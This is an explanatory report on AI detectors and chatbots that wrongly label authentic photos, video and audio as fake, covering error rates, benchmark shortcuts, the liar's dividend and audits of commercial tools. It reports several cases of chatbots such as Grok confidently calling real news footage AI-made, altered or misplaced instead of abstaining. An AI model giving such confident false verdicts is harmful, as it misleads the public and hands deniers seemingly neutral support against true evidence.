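# When AI Systems Call Authentic Evidence Fake: Error Rates, Harms and How to Weigh Them

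## What it means to brand authentic evidence as fake

In March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. A user of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether a photograph of the scene was real, and Grok repeatedly labelled it AI-generated. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact traced the photograph to a street near the station and matched its details to other images of the fire (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026).

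A false accusation is a verdict that authentic material is fake. The opposite error, a verdict that fabricated or deceptively altered material is authentic, is a missed fake. Most discussion of deepfakes (realistic images, video and audio made or altered by AI) concerns missed fakes. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, an article on evidence before the International Criminal Court, calls that only half of the problem, since a court or a public can also reject something true.

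Two kinds of tool now label authentic evidence as fake. A detector is software built to score media for signs that AI made or altered it. An assistant is a general chatbot, such as Grok, Gemini or ChatGPT, that people also ask whether media is real.

### Three verdicts that can discredit true material

"Made by AI" is the bluntest accusation because it means that no camera recorded the scene. Grok produced this accusation about the Glasgow photograph.

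To call a recording "altered" is to accept that it was made but deny that it shows what happened. After a gunman killed the US activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, authentic video of the shooting spread on X. In one reply, Grok's account described it as "a meme edit" with effects added for comedy and said that Kirk was fine. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an AFP report published by eNCA, recorded this reply and quoted the forensic scientist Hany Farid, whose firm had analysed several of the videos and found no tampering.

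The remaining verdict is that the evidence is real but old or from elsewhere. *Grok, is that Gaza?*, by Orsini and Mahieddine, describes an AFP photograph of a starving nine-year-old girl, taken in Gaza City on 2 August 2025, which Grok placed in Yemen in October 2018. Nobody in that exchange disputed that it was a real photograph, but it lost its value as evidence about Gaza, and people accused a French member of parliament who had posted it of spreading disinformation. In a wider analysis of chatbots, Full Fact found that ChatGPT had also given this verdict on video of the Glasgow fire, matching it to a fire in Tel Aviv in October 2024.

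A detector examines a file and cannot determine where or when someone made it, so it can neither commit the misplacing error nor correct it. False-positive rates from detector tests therefore leave this error out, and only tests of assistants can detect it. The claim that footage is misplaced is also the easiest of these accusations to believe, because it is so often right. In GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of the human rights organisation WITNESS point out that most misleading footage online, audio aside, is either old or misplaced material or the product of ordinary editing software.

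### The touched-up photograph

The charge that a picture has been "altered" can be literally true even if the picture misleads nobody. If a photographer uses an AI tool to brighten a genuine news picture, is the result fake?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real or Fake*, explain why a two-way label is inadequate by separating two channels of evidence in an image. The camera channel consists of the traces that a sensor and the camera's own processing leave in the pixels. The semantic channel is the content of the scene, including who and what is there and how the parts relate. AI retouching damages the camera traces but is meant to leave the scene unchanged. AI tampering, such as inserting an object, damages the camera traces and changes part of the scene. A fully synthetic image was never captured by a camera, though its scene may be coherent. A single "fake" label for all of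 these, in their words, "conflates processing history with factual fidelity". In the case of the brightened news picture, AI did process the file and the event did happen, but a binary label can convey only one of these facts.

Makers of detectors differ on whether an authentic photograph retouched with AI should be flagged. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for the ratings company NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) used AI tools to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary background in 15 authentic photographs related to the US–Iran war. Of the five detectors they tested, ScamAI flagged 93% of the retouched pictures as AI-generated, AI or Not 87% and ZeroGPT 80%, while Hive and Sightengine each flagged 27%. ScamAI's co-founder told the auditors that his company classes a real image with any AI filter on it as AI-manipulated. Sightengine's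 founder said that its base model is made to flag images that are fully generated or heavily edited. By their makers' definitions, ScamAI was nearly always right on this set, and Sightengine was right to pass most of the pictures. The figures can be treated as error rates only after someone decides whether such pictures should be flagged, and Blachez and colleagues found no industry consensus on that.

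The strict definition has some merit, because enhancement tools redraw pixels and sometimes get them wrong. An AFP report in Al-Monitor (2026) on authentic war images "enhanced" with AI describes a widely published picture of a US pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait, in which he seems to have four fingers on each hand. Blurring a background can also remove the shop sign or skyline that a fact-checker needs to locate a scene. But a strict definition also covers a lot of ordinary photography. As anlen and Vázquez Llorente note, iPhone features such as Portrait Mode and Night mode use AI before anyone edits the picture.

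Platforms and regulators have run into the same difficulty. Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that the site PetaPixel found that using Adobe's generative fill on a "tiny speck" of a real photo triggered the label. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info", as it recounts in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new wording avoids the false accusation because it claims very little. The European Union's voluntary labelling code, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), had a first draft that required publishers to sort material into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The law firm Freshfields reports that the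 final text drops this requirement but still supplies separate icons for fully generated and AI-modified content.

Even the people who label benchmark images sometimes can't tell whether an image is AI-generated. *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark of images from the web, gives annotators an "Uncertain" option for pictures whose odd patches might come from AI, compression or design work. If a test mixes retouched photographs with untouched ones, its false-positive rate will depend on that choice as much as on the detector, so the test should score the two groups separately.

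### Four outcomes, two error rates and a threshold

Once an item has an agreed label, a verdict on it can turn out in four ways.

| | Tool's verdict: real | Tool's verdict: fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic item** | correct clearance | false accusation (false positive) |
| **Fake item** | missed fake (false negative) | correct accusation |

The false-positive rate is the share of authentic items that a tool labels fake, and the miss rate is the share of fakes that it labels authentic. The two rates have different denominators, so adding more fakes to a test does not change the false-positive rate.

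Most detectors output a score, and somebody picks a threshold above which the score counts as "fake". Suppose five real photographs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and five fakes score 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one of the five real photographs (a false-positive rate of 20%) and misses two of the five fakes (a miss rate of 40%). Raising the threshold to 0.7 eliminates the false positives but increases the miss rate to 60%. Lowering it to 0.22 catches every fake but wrongly flags two of the five real photographs. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind does.

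Researchers who want a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold usually use ROC-AUC. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The ten images above make 25 pairs of one fake and one real photograph, and the fake has the higher score in 21 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 21/25, or 0.84.

Because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high while the verdicts are poor. If every score in the example were halved, the order would not change and the ROC-AUC would still be 0.84, but no fake would reach 0.5 and the detector would miss all of them. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1.43 million images, reports a similar case, in which a detector had a ROC-AUC of about 0.92 on the output of one image generator but caught only 35% of those images at the default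 threshold of 0.5. The opposite can also happen, with many real photographs scoring above the threshold despite a high ROC-AUC. Readers therefore can't work out from ROC-AUC alone how many real photographs a detector will call fake.

### How the tools reach a verdict

A detector is a classifier that developers build by gathering media they know to be real and media they know to be synthetic, then adjusting a neural network until its output separates the two. The network learns statistical regularities, such as sensor noise, compression traces or patterns left by a generator, and uses them to score each new file. The calculation uses no information about the event itself. The score's reliability also depends on how closely the new file matches the training material. In February 2024, anlen and Vázquez Llorente tested free and low-cost tools and found that one trained on AI-generated images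 rated a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin as probably real. They also found that most online detectors publish too little about their training for a user to know what a percentage means.

An assistant usually runs no forensic test. It is a language model that generates a plausible reply from the image, the user's wording and often the results of a web search. Factnameh's report on the Iran war, *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, explains that the model guesses at the content partly from the words of the question, so the same picture can get different answers in different languages. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) advises users not to ask "Is this real?" because the question leads the model to guess beyond the image. The reply also depends heavily on what other people have written. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) followed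 Grok's answers about an AI-generated video. After X users attached a community note, a crowd-written correction, Grok cited the note 67 times as grounds for calling the video inauthentic. Grok judged another fake, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, to be real because it relied on accurate news reports of the fighting. In that case Grok missed a fake, but the same reliance on surrounding text will lead it to call real footage fake when that text is wrong. Abstaining when the evidence is weak would prevent many of these errors. NewsGuard, in the AFP report on the Kirk shooting, blamed rising error rates partly on chatbots' growing tendency to answer everything.

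A watermark check looks only for an invisible signal that some AI companies embed in whatever their tools produce. Google's version is SynthID. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Damage On USS Gerald R. Ford*, found a SynthID mark in a supposed video of a damaged aircraft carrier, which showed that someone had created or edited the file with Google's AI. Editing alone can leave the mark, as it did in the AI-enhanced picture of the pilot in Kuwait. The absence of a mark proves little, because another company's tool may have made the file. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* describes a clip of Donald Trump with no SynthID mark and a Hive score of 0.2%. The fact-checkers did not treat those results as conclusive, so they also asked experts and considered whether ordinary video editing had caused the glitch.

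Provenance is the documented origin and edit history of a file, and checking it means reading records rather than analyzing the image itself. The records may be a news agency's caption and date, or a cryptographic credential in the C2PA format, an industry standard for logging how a file was made and who changed it. Such records are the obvious way to correct the misplacing error. When Grok said that another photograph of a starving child in Gaza came from Yemen in 2016, the German broadcaster DW refuted it with agency metadata that gave the child's name, the refugee camp and the date, 23 July 2025. Records also have limits, which Dashti sets out. A credential cannot prove that the event happened as someone describes it. A hash, a digital fingerprint of a file, shows that nobody has changed the file since an investigator collected it, but not that it was authentic to begin with. A missing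 record is no sign of fakery, because messaging apps and platforms strip metadata and most witnesses film on ordinary phones.

### Why most accusations can be wrong

Even when the false-positive rate is low, most accusations can be wrong if fakes make up only a small share of the items that people check (low prevalence).

Imagine a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images, and give it 10,000 images of which 2% are fake. There are 200 fakes, and it catches 180. There are 9,800 real images, and it accuses 490. Of its 670 flags, 73% are wrong. Now give the same detector a batch in which half the images are fake:

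| Out of 10,000 images | 2% fake | 50% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct accusations | 180 | 4,500 |
| False accusations | 490 | 250 |
| Missed fakes | 20 | 500 |
| Share of accusations that are wrong | 73% | 5% |

With F for the false-positive rate, M for the miss rate and P for the prevalence, the general formula is:

**share of accusations that are wrong = F × (1 − P) ÷ [F × (1 − P) + (1 − M) × P]**

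When about 5% of images are fake, half of the images this detector flags as fake are real. If only 2% are fake, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%, or one real image in 500, for just 10% of its flags to be wrong.

Overall accuracy, the figure that ScamAI and AI or Not both advertise on their websites, doesn't show any of this. In the 2% batch, the detector classifies 94.9% of the images correctly, but a program that called every image real would classify 98% correctly.

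The formula assumes that the error rates hold for the images people actually submit, which may be blurrier or more compressed than test images. Prevalence, the share of fakes among submitted items, is even harder to estimate. It is probably higher than the share among all images online, because people tend to check what already looks odd to them, and it could jump during a war. Benchmarks give little guidance on prevalence because their designers choose the mix. The main test set in REALIS, for example, is half real and half synthetic, which suits a comparison of detectors but is very different from what a newsroom receives on a quiet day.

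The same arithmetic applies to a single score. In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours of his death. Blachez and colleagues recount that X users replied with a screenshot of a result from Hive, which rated the clip 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. The video was authentic. The café posted other pictures of the visit, and PolitiFact matched the interior to older footage. Suppose Hive's score had been perfectly calibrated for a mix of half real and half fake videos. If only 2% of the videos that people check are fake, a score of 96.9% would mean a 39% chance that the video is fake. People who saw the screenshot could not make that correction, and few would have known it was needed.

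### The liar's dividend

People who shared the Hive score were using a machine's mistake to deny something true. The idea that deepfakes would help people deny the truth is older than these tools. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely claiming that authentic evidence is fabricated.

*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) starts from the point that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. Deepfakes help a person deny a true accusation in two ways. The person can fabricate a recording that contradicts the accusation, though someone may expose it. Or they can call the genuine recording a deepfake. This takes almost no effort, and it works better the more the public has heard about deepfakes, because a sceptical audience can doubt real recordings as easily as false ones. Perversely, this "liar's dividend"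 therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. Chesney and Citron expected it to grow further because distrust of the news media had already made "fake news" a handy reply to awkward facts, and because people look for excuses to ignore evidence they dislike.

This was a forecast based on psychology and the politics of the time, not on measurements of whether such denials succeed. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested such denials experimentally in *The Liar's Dividend*. They found that false claims of misinformation raised support for politicians when the scandal was reported in writing, but were largely ineffective against video.

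In Chesney and Citron's account, the liar can raise only the general doubt that anything might be fake, so this recording might be too. The audience can see that the speaker has a motive, and nothing ties the doubt to the recording in question. When a detection tool wrongly labels a recording fake, the claim is about that particular file, often includes a number, and comes from software with no visible stake in the dispute. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) draws the same contrast between asserting that an image is AI-generated and presenting what looks like scientific proof. Some of the "proof" it documents was bogus, including apparently fabricated heatmaps of genuine photographs from a strike in Tehran, posted alongside outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT.

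A denier can also run a real image through several detectors, share a screenshot from one that calls it fake, and leave out the results that disagree. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of real images, and their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would flag a given real image 23% of the time. The true figure for such a set would be lower, because the same blur or compression can mislead several detectors at once, so their mistakes are surely not independent.

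The claim to test is that when an AI system wrongly calls real evidence fake, the error gives a denier seemingly neutral support and makes a false denial more effective than the denier's word alone. It could be wrong if tools rarely label real material fake under realistic conditions, if deniers do just as well without them, or if audiences discount a detector's score when a politician cites it. A false accusation can also do damage when no one is lying. Nobody stood to gain from calling the Glasgow photograph fake, but the person who asked Grok about it still got the wrong answer.

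## Benchmark results: how often detectors flag real photographs, and why

Detectors vary widely in how often they flag real photographs. Gushchin and colleagues, who built the REALIS benchmark, tested detectors on clean real images at the default threshold of 0.5. The false-positive rate averaged 16%, but LASTED flagged less than 0.05% of the images, MaskSim 41–43% and EFFORT 52–59%. All the detectors had an advantage because the researchers had first retrained them on REALIS's training images.

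A very low false-alarm rate may only mean that a detector rarely labels anything fake. On the hardest images in REALIS, LASTED ranked fakes above real images fairly well (a ROC-AUC of 0.81) but caught only 12% of the fakes, because it scored nearly every image below the threshold for labeling it fake. The average detector caught about 45%. If 2% of the images that people check are fake, about 95% of the images flagged by a detector with average detection and false-alarm rates would be real. For LASTED, that share would be at most 17%, but it would miss 88% of the fakes.

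A detector can raise its F1, a common summary score, by flagging images as fake too readily. F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and it doesn't count real images correctly identified as real. EFFORT ranked second by F1 on the hardest images even though it flagged 59% of the real ones.

### How REALIS matches real and fake images

A detector can score well by recognising the subject if the real half of a test consists of holiday snapshots and the fake half of fantasy portraits. To prevent this, Gushchin and colleagues derived every fake from a real image. They filtered 13 million web images down to 2.9 million. One AI model described each picture, another rewrote the description as a prompt of about 35 to 50 words, and three or four of the 42 image generators then produced versions of the scene. They also took limits on brightness,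 complexity and quality from the real images and applied them to both halves. They kept each real image together with all its generated counterparts, so that no detector could be tested on a near-copy of an image it had trained on.

For the hardest set, REALIS-Expert, they summarised each image's content and quality in 12 numbers and kept images from the parts of that 12-number space where real and fake images were about equally common. They deliberately didn't select images for having fooled existing detectors, since that would have tied the test to those detectors' weaknesses. They acknowledge that fine pixel patterns can still separate two images that match on all 12 numbers.

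The researchers then damaged the images using a set of 35 transformations in eleven groups, including blur, noise, colour changes, cropping, JPEG compression and compression by neural networks. For each image, the program drew one to five groups, applied one transformation from each group at one of five strengths, and shrank the result in three out of four cases.

On the damaged version of the hardest set, the best off-the-shelf conventional detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.550, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best detector retrained on REALIS reached 0.752. Gushchin and colleagues also tested 18 vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, as assistants do. The models' median score fell from 0.625 on clean images to 0.538 on damaged ones. Scores on older benchmarks predicted these results poorly. RINE, for example, scored 0.973 on GenImage,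 a widely used test from 2023, but 0.443 on the damaged REALIS images.

Gushchin and colleagues are not quite consistent about which type of error increases. They write in their introduction that the decline is "driven largely by increased false positives on real images". Their results support this for vision-language models, which made more false accusations and missed fewer fakes under every group of distortions. Conventional detectors, however, generally made more errors of both kinds, and JPEG and repeated compression especially increased their misses. Under neural compression, false positives rose more than misses for these detectors too. The transformations were applied in chains, so none of these results isolates the effect of a single step. But platforms routinely recompress pictures as JPEGs, and with a conventional detector this may cause more missed fakes than false accusations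 against real photographs.

The average false-positive rate for clean pictures also varied with their content, rising from 8.8% for the least attractive fifth to 16.0% for the most attractive fifth, as scored by an automatic aesthetics model. Pictures with many recognisable objects had a slightly lower rate than pictures with one or none. Detectors may therefore be more likely to wrongly flag a well-composed press photograph than a cluttered snapshot.

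### Why handling makes a real photograph look synthetic

Detectors usually rely on details too fine for people to notice, and ordinary handling changes those details. It can erase the marks left by a camera or a generator, or add marks that resemble a generator's. Whether a real photograph is then flagged depends on which marks the detector learned to use.

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which makes fakes look real to detectors that check that detail for a generator's traces. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), a frame from the video generator Wan2.2 lost most of its high-frequency content after ten rounds of social-media compression, and its spectrum then looked more like that of a real frame than that of the generator's own output.

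A detector that treats missing detail as suspicious will wrongly flag some real photographs that have lost detail through compression. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) set detectors to flag 5% of real photographs, then re-saved 300 real photographs at JPEG quality 75, a moderate setting. His own detectors flagged 14.9–18.6% of the re-saved photographs. SimLBR, which relies more on what the picture shows, flagged 3.7–5.7% across the kinds of processing he tried.

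Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Fusion Under Component Failure*. They combined three open detectors into an ensemble and tested it on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. It made 106 errors, 66 of them real faces flagged as fake. The misclassified images were more compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the rest. But in a sample of this collection, the real faces were more compressed than the fake ones, at 0.24 bytes per pixel against 0.43. Since most of the errors were on real faces, the misclassified images would probably look more compressed even if compression had caused none of the errors. Singh and colleagues also warn against reading the link as a clean result.

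**Blur.** The best-explained false positives come from detectors that rely on a quirk of modern image generators. Many generators first compose a picture in compressed form, then use a network called a decoder to turn it into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it. A generated picture hardly changes when it is run through the same autoencoder, because it already has the form that this decoder produces, while a camera photograph changes more.

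AEROBLADE flags an image as AI-generated if an autoencoder can reproduce it closely. Autoencoders also reproduce blurred photographs closely, because these have little fine detail to lose. When Pandey slightly blurred real photographs from GenImage, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of them at a threshold meant to flag 5%.

Pandey's detector, also called Déjà VAE, learns from real photographs alone, with autoencoder copies of them standing in for fakes. The copies are a little smoother than the originals, so the detector can learn that smooth means fake. To block this lesson, he added a blurred version of each training photograph and labelled it real, with just enough blur to match the copy's loss of detail. He then tested what happened without those blurred examples:

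| Detector and test photographs | Blurred real photos flagged, with blurred examples in training | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Paired version, GenImage | 4.0% | 39.9% |
| Paired version, Chameleon | 2.5% | 38.9% |
| Single-image version, GenImage | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Single-image version, Chameleon | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Single-image version, Synthbuster | 3.0% | 16.8% |

(The paired version compares a picture with its autoencoder copy, and the single-image version looks at the picture alone.)

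This is about as close as the literature comes to a controlled demonstration of why detectors flag real photographs as fake. But the remedy also made the detector miss more fakes. The blurred examples lowered the paired version's catch rate on GenImage by 8.6 percentage points. When Pandey mildly blurred generated images in the same way, the share that the single-image version caught fell from 88% to 61%.

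**Resizing.** Resizing a photograph computes each new pixel from several old ones, which changes the noise and fine texture and can affect how often detectors flag it. Pandey tested detectors on Synthbuster, a benchmark that pairs each fake with a camera photograph, after shrinking the photographs to the sizes of the fakes. Every detector flagged between 3.1% and 8.0% of the photographs in most groups, but the single-image version of Déjà VAE flagged 14.6% of the group he had shrunk least. Training on randomly resized and recompressed pictures didn't fix the problem, and false alarms on resized real photographs roughly doubled.

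Before saving a picture, a modern phone merges several exposures, removes noise and sharpens motion blur, partly with neural networks. These networks resemble those in image generators, so their output might carry similar traces. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, argues that phones now compute photographs rather than take them, and reports that most detectors lost accuracy on images straight from an iPhone. The same detectors did well on web images, but most of those were smaller and compressed, so the comparison can't show that the phone's processing caused the drop.

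von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tried the idea at scale. They ran twelve detectors on up to 9,115 real phone photographs, drawn from a pool of 935,399. They counted a photograph as real if a camera had captured the scene, whatever the phone did to it afterwards. For each detector they chose the threshold at which it made both kinds of error equally often on a reference set. With fakes from an older type of generator in the reference set, several detectors flagged 11% of the phone photographs or fewer. With modern fakes, those same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. UnivFD, which von Stryk and Keuper judged the most usable of the twelve, went from 0.2% to 39.1%.

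The test method explains much of these alarming figures. None of the detectors had a ROC-AUC above 0.624 on the modern fakes, and some were below 0.5. If the scores of real and fake images follow similar bell curves, a threshold that equalises the false positive and false negative rates for such detectors will flag roughly 40% to 55% of the real images in the reference set itself. UnivFD's 39.1% on phone photographs is therefore unsurprising for a detector that can barely recognise modern fakes. The 91% is well above that range, which suggests that at least one detector has a real problem with phone photographs.

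Von Stryk and Keuper also could not test the newest phones, which matter most. The most common model in their pool is the iPhone 6, which predates neural processing, and only 212 of the 935,399 photographs came from phones released in 2021 or later. Whether detectors wrongly flag photographs from the newest phones more often is still an open question.

JPEG AI, a new image standard, compresses and restores pictures with neural networks, one of which redraws the picture from a compact code. The decoder in an image generator does something similar, so a real photograph saved as JPEG AI can pick up traces that detectors associate with AI. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) found that detectors tend to call JPEG AI images synthetic, while ordinary JPEG has roughly the opposite effect. False positives also rose under neural compression in REALIS. Preliminary tests in the 2024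 paper suggest that adding JPEG AI images to the training data may help. If phones or platforms adopt the format before developers retrain their detectors, the detectors could start flagging many untouched photographs as fake.

### Combining detectors does not remove the problem

Singh and colleagues built their ensemble in the hope that several detectors together would be safer than one. Three detectors produced five scores, and a further model combined them into one verdict.

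On the face images, the ensemble and its best single detector were both right 94.7% of the time, but the ensemble flagged 6.6% of the real faces as fake, about nine times the single detector's 0.7%. If 1% of the images in a stream were fake, Singh and colleagues calculate that 87% of the ensemble's flags would be wrong, compared with 43% of the single detector's.

Taking the highest of the five scores was much worse. One detector, Nonescape, had flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces as fake, and using the highest score preserved those errors, which lowered accuracy to about 72%. The ensemble did beat its best single detector when the researchers refitted it on labelled faces from the same collection, but a newsroom facing a new kind of image would rarely have such labels.

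Some false accusations came from software faults. When the researchers fed the ensemble a one-pixel image, only one of its five scores could be computed. That score was 0.019, a confident "real", but the ensemble put the chance of AI generation at 0.9985 because its combining model had never learned to handle missing scores and treated them as evidence of AI. Another time, a fault in the graphics software silently blanked three of the scores, and the same document received 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. Singh and colleagues propose that the system abstain unless at least two different detectors have returned a score. One team's experience with one system can't show how common such faults are. But neither fault would appear in an ordinary benchmark, and none of the 2,080 normal test images caused a detector to fail.

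### When a benchmark gives the answer away

Chameleon is a set of difficult images from the web, meant to test detectors under realistic conditions. Pandey noticed that all 14,863 real images in the set are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A program that checks only the width and labels anything other than 500 pixels "generated" catches 99.99% of the fakes and mislabels no real images. Outside the benchmark, the same program would label almost every real photograph fake.

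Patrick Grommelt and colleagues had earlier found a comparable flaw in GenImage. Its real images are JPEG files and its fakes are PNG files, which use lossless compression. A detector trained on it can learn to treat traces of JPEG compression as a sign of authenticity, and a real photograph without those traces would then look suspicious. The faces that Singh and colleagues used have a similar problem, because the compression settings stored in each file were enough to separate the real faces from the fakes.

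A detector may not use a shortcut that exists in the data. Pandey gave Chameleon's fakes the same dimensions as its real images and separated the effect of losing the size cue from the effect of resizing and re-saving. Losing the cue lowered the share of fakes that SimLBR caught by 2.4 percentage points, while resizing and re-saving lowered it by 5.8. The detectors he tested resize or crop every image to a fixed square before analyzing it, which removes most of the size cue.

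Even when real and fake images are carefully matched in size, the matching method can change which detector catches more fakes. On Synthbuster, Pandey tried two ways of giving the real photographs the same dimensions as the fakes. His detector caught 4.4 percentage points more fakes than SimLBR when he shrank the photographs, but 9.7 points fewer when he cropped them. The generated images and the detectors were the same both times.

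The shortcuts are at least as bad in video. A compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from their neighbours. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated real from generated clips in the benchmark GenVidBench with a ROC-AUC of 0.999 using only the number of frames of each type. This worked because the real clips were longer than the generated ones and had different encodings.

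They also tested how often detectors flag real clips from outside their own benchmark. They trained simple classifiers on several kinds of evidence, including features from two published detectors, and set each one to flag 5% of the real clips in its own benchmark. Each of the four main classifiers then flagged at least 15% of the real clips in at least one other collection, and in the worst case 100%. Changing only the codec or the frame rate could shift the rate by tens of percentage points. When the researchers processed all the collections identically, every remaining rate of 15% or more involved a single benchmark, AIGVDBench, so differences in file preparation explained part of the problem. Resetting the threshold on real clips from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the classifiers then caught fewer fakes.

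### Where missed fakes are the commoner error

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that detectors facing unfamiliar generators mostly err by calling fakes real rather than by calling real photographs fake. Their explanation is that a detector learns the particular flaws of the fakes in its training set, so it labels images real when a new generator doesn't produce those flaws.

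Their remedy is to shift the scores. Let f(x) be a detector's raw score for image x, with anything above zero counting as fake. If a new generator's fakes all score lower by about the same amount, then subtracting a constant α from every score can restore the best dividing line:

**call x fake if f(x) − α > 0**

When a small labelled sample is available, the method uses the α that gives the lowest sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. This sum gives the two errors equal weight, though other weightings are possible. Catching fakes that score too low requires a negative α, which also pushes real images towards a "fake" label. The derivation assumes that real images look the same in use as they did in training. The results on blur and resizing show that this assumption often fails, and a correction based only on new fakes could then cause many real images to be flagged as fake.

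Images full of text show the same leaning towards misses. *TextFake* is a benchmark of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated screenshots, documents and news pages in 28 languages. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TextFake*, report results for real and fake images separately, which makes both error rates visible:

| Tool | Real images flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| DFFreq | 0.4% | 67.5% |
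| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 6.6% | 44.9% |
| GAPL | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| AIDE | 42.3% | 93.2% |

Four of these six tools correctly identified more than 93% of the real images but missed between 45% and 68% of the fakes. The sharp edges of letters probably obscure the faint patterns that many detectors look for. AIDE did worse than guessing. GAPL had the best overall accuracy, 79.3%, but flagged more than one in six real images as fake.

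DFFreq rarely flagged unaltered real images, but its results changed sharply when the images were altered. After JPEG compression, it classified every image as real, so it flagged no authentic images but missed every fake. After the researchers added random noise, it flagged 98.8% of the real images. It flagged 80.7% of them after the researchers added moiré, the rippled pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen. People often photograph screens to preserve messages as evidence. With the same threshold, the detector's false-positive rate could be near zero or near 100%, depending on what had happened to the file beforehand.

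Zhang and colleagues didn't test the three chatbot models on these distortions. The models' low false-positive rates on clean screenshots therefore don't contradict the REALIS finding that processing makes vision-language models more likely to answer "fake", although the REALIS figures come from different models.

Compression can make speech detectors misjudge either genuine or fake recordings, depending on the codec. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that at low bitrates the neural codecs DAC and EnCodec mainly made genuine speech harder to recognise as genuine, while X-Codec interfered more with recognising fakes. Some developers prepare detectors for AI-generated voices by running real speech through a neural codec and labelling the result fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*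 (2026) reports that detectors trained this way learn to associate the codec's traces with fakery, which would make them more likely to flag genuine recordings that had only been compressed.

Blur also causes false flags in video. In *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026), the real clips that a detector wrongly flagged tended to be blurry or to have plain but textured backgrounds, and most of the difficult clips had little movement.

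### From benchmark rates to real use

A benchmark's false-positive rate is an average over the images its designers chose. Gushchin and colleagues reasonably removed low-resolution and watermarked pictures, collages and images dominated by text, because these could have given detectors a shortcut. But people who ask whether an image is real often have one of these kinds, such as a cropped screenshot of a post or a frame with a broadcaster's logo.

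Benchmark designers also choose how heavily to degrade the test images. Gushchin and colleagues describe their processing as mostly moderate, yet by their own count 48% of the transformations in the released test sets are at the two highest of five strengths. The transformations include deliberate attacks on detectors, which an ordinary photograph would not undergo by accident. The processed images may therefore be more degraded than a photograph uploaded once to a social network. A video forwarded through a dozen messaging groups could easily be more degraded than the test images.

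Another difficulty is that most of these tests use open research detectors with a cut-off of 0.5 or one the researchers set themselves, whereas commercial tools have their own models and cut-offs. Singh and colleagues left out commercial tools because outsiders can't inspect them.

Perhaps the largest gap between benchmarks and actual use is that people tend to check pictures that look odd to them. A picture may look odd because it is blurred, heavily compressed or shot at night through a phone's noise reduction, and several of these conditions also raise detectors' false-positive rates. The real images that people submit may therefore be the ones a detector is most likely to get wrong. If so, even an accurate benchmark rate would be too low for those images. Measuring this would require a sample of files that people actually submit, with the authenticity of each established independently,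 and none of these benchmarks has one.

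## Audits of the detection tools the public uses

Someone with a suspicious photograph is more likely to upload it to a commercial website than to run a research detector, but tests of those websites are far smaller than the benchmarks. NewsGuard ran the best-known test in late April and early May 2026. Blachez and colleagues gave 15 authentic images of the US–Iran war, from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press, The New York Times and Google Earth, to ScamAI, ZeroGPT, AI or Not, Hive and Sightengine. They used the free or cheapest version of each tool and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

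They also made two edited copies of each image. One had the minor touch-up to lighting and background. For the other, they asked an AI tool to change what the picture showed, for instance by adding a missile hitting a ship, putting smoke over a nuclear site or swapping the flags. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each edited five of the 15 images, and the auditors cropped out Gemini's watermark.

The table gives both kinds of error, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

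| Tool | Real images flagged | Heavily edited images missed |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (16–68%) | 3 of 15 (4–48%) |
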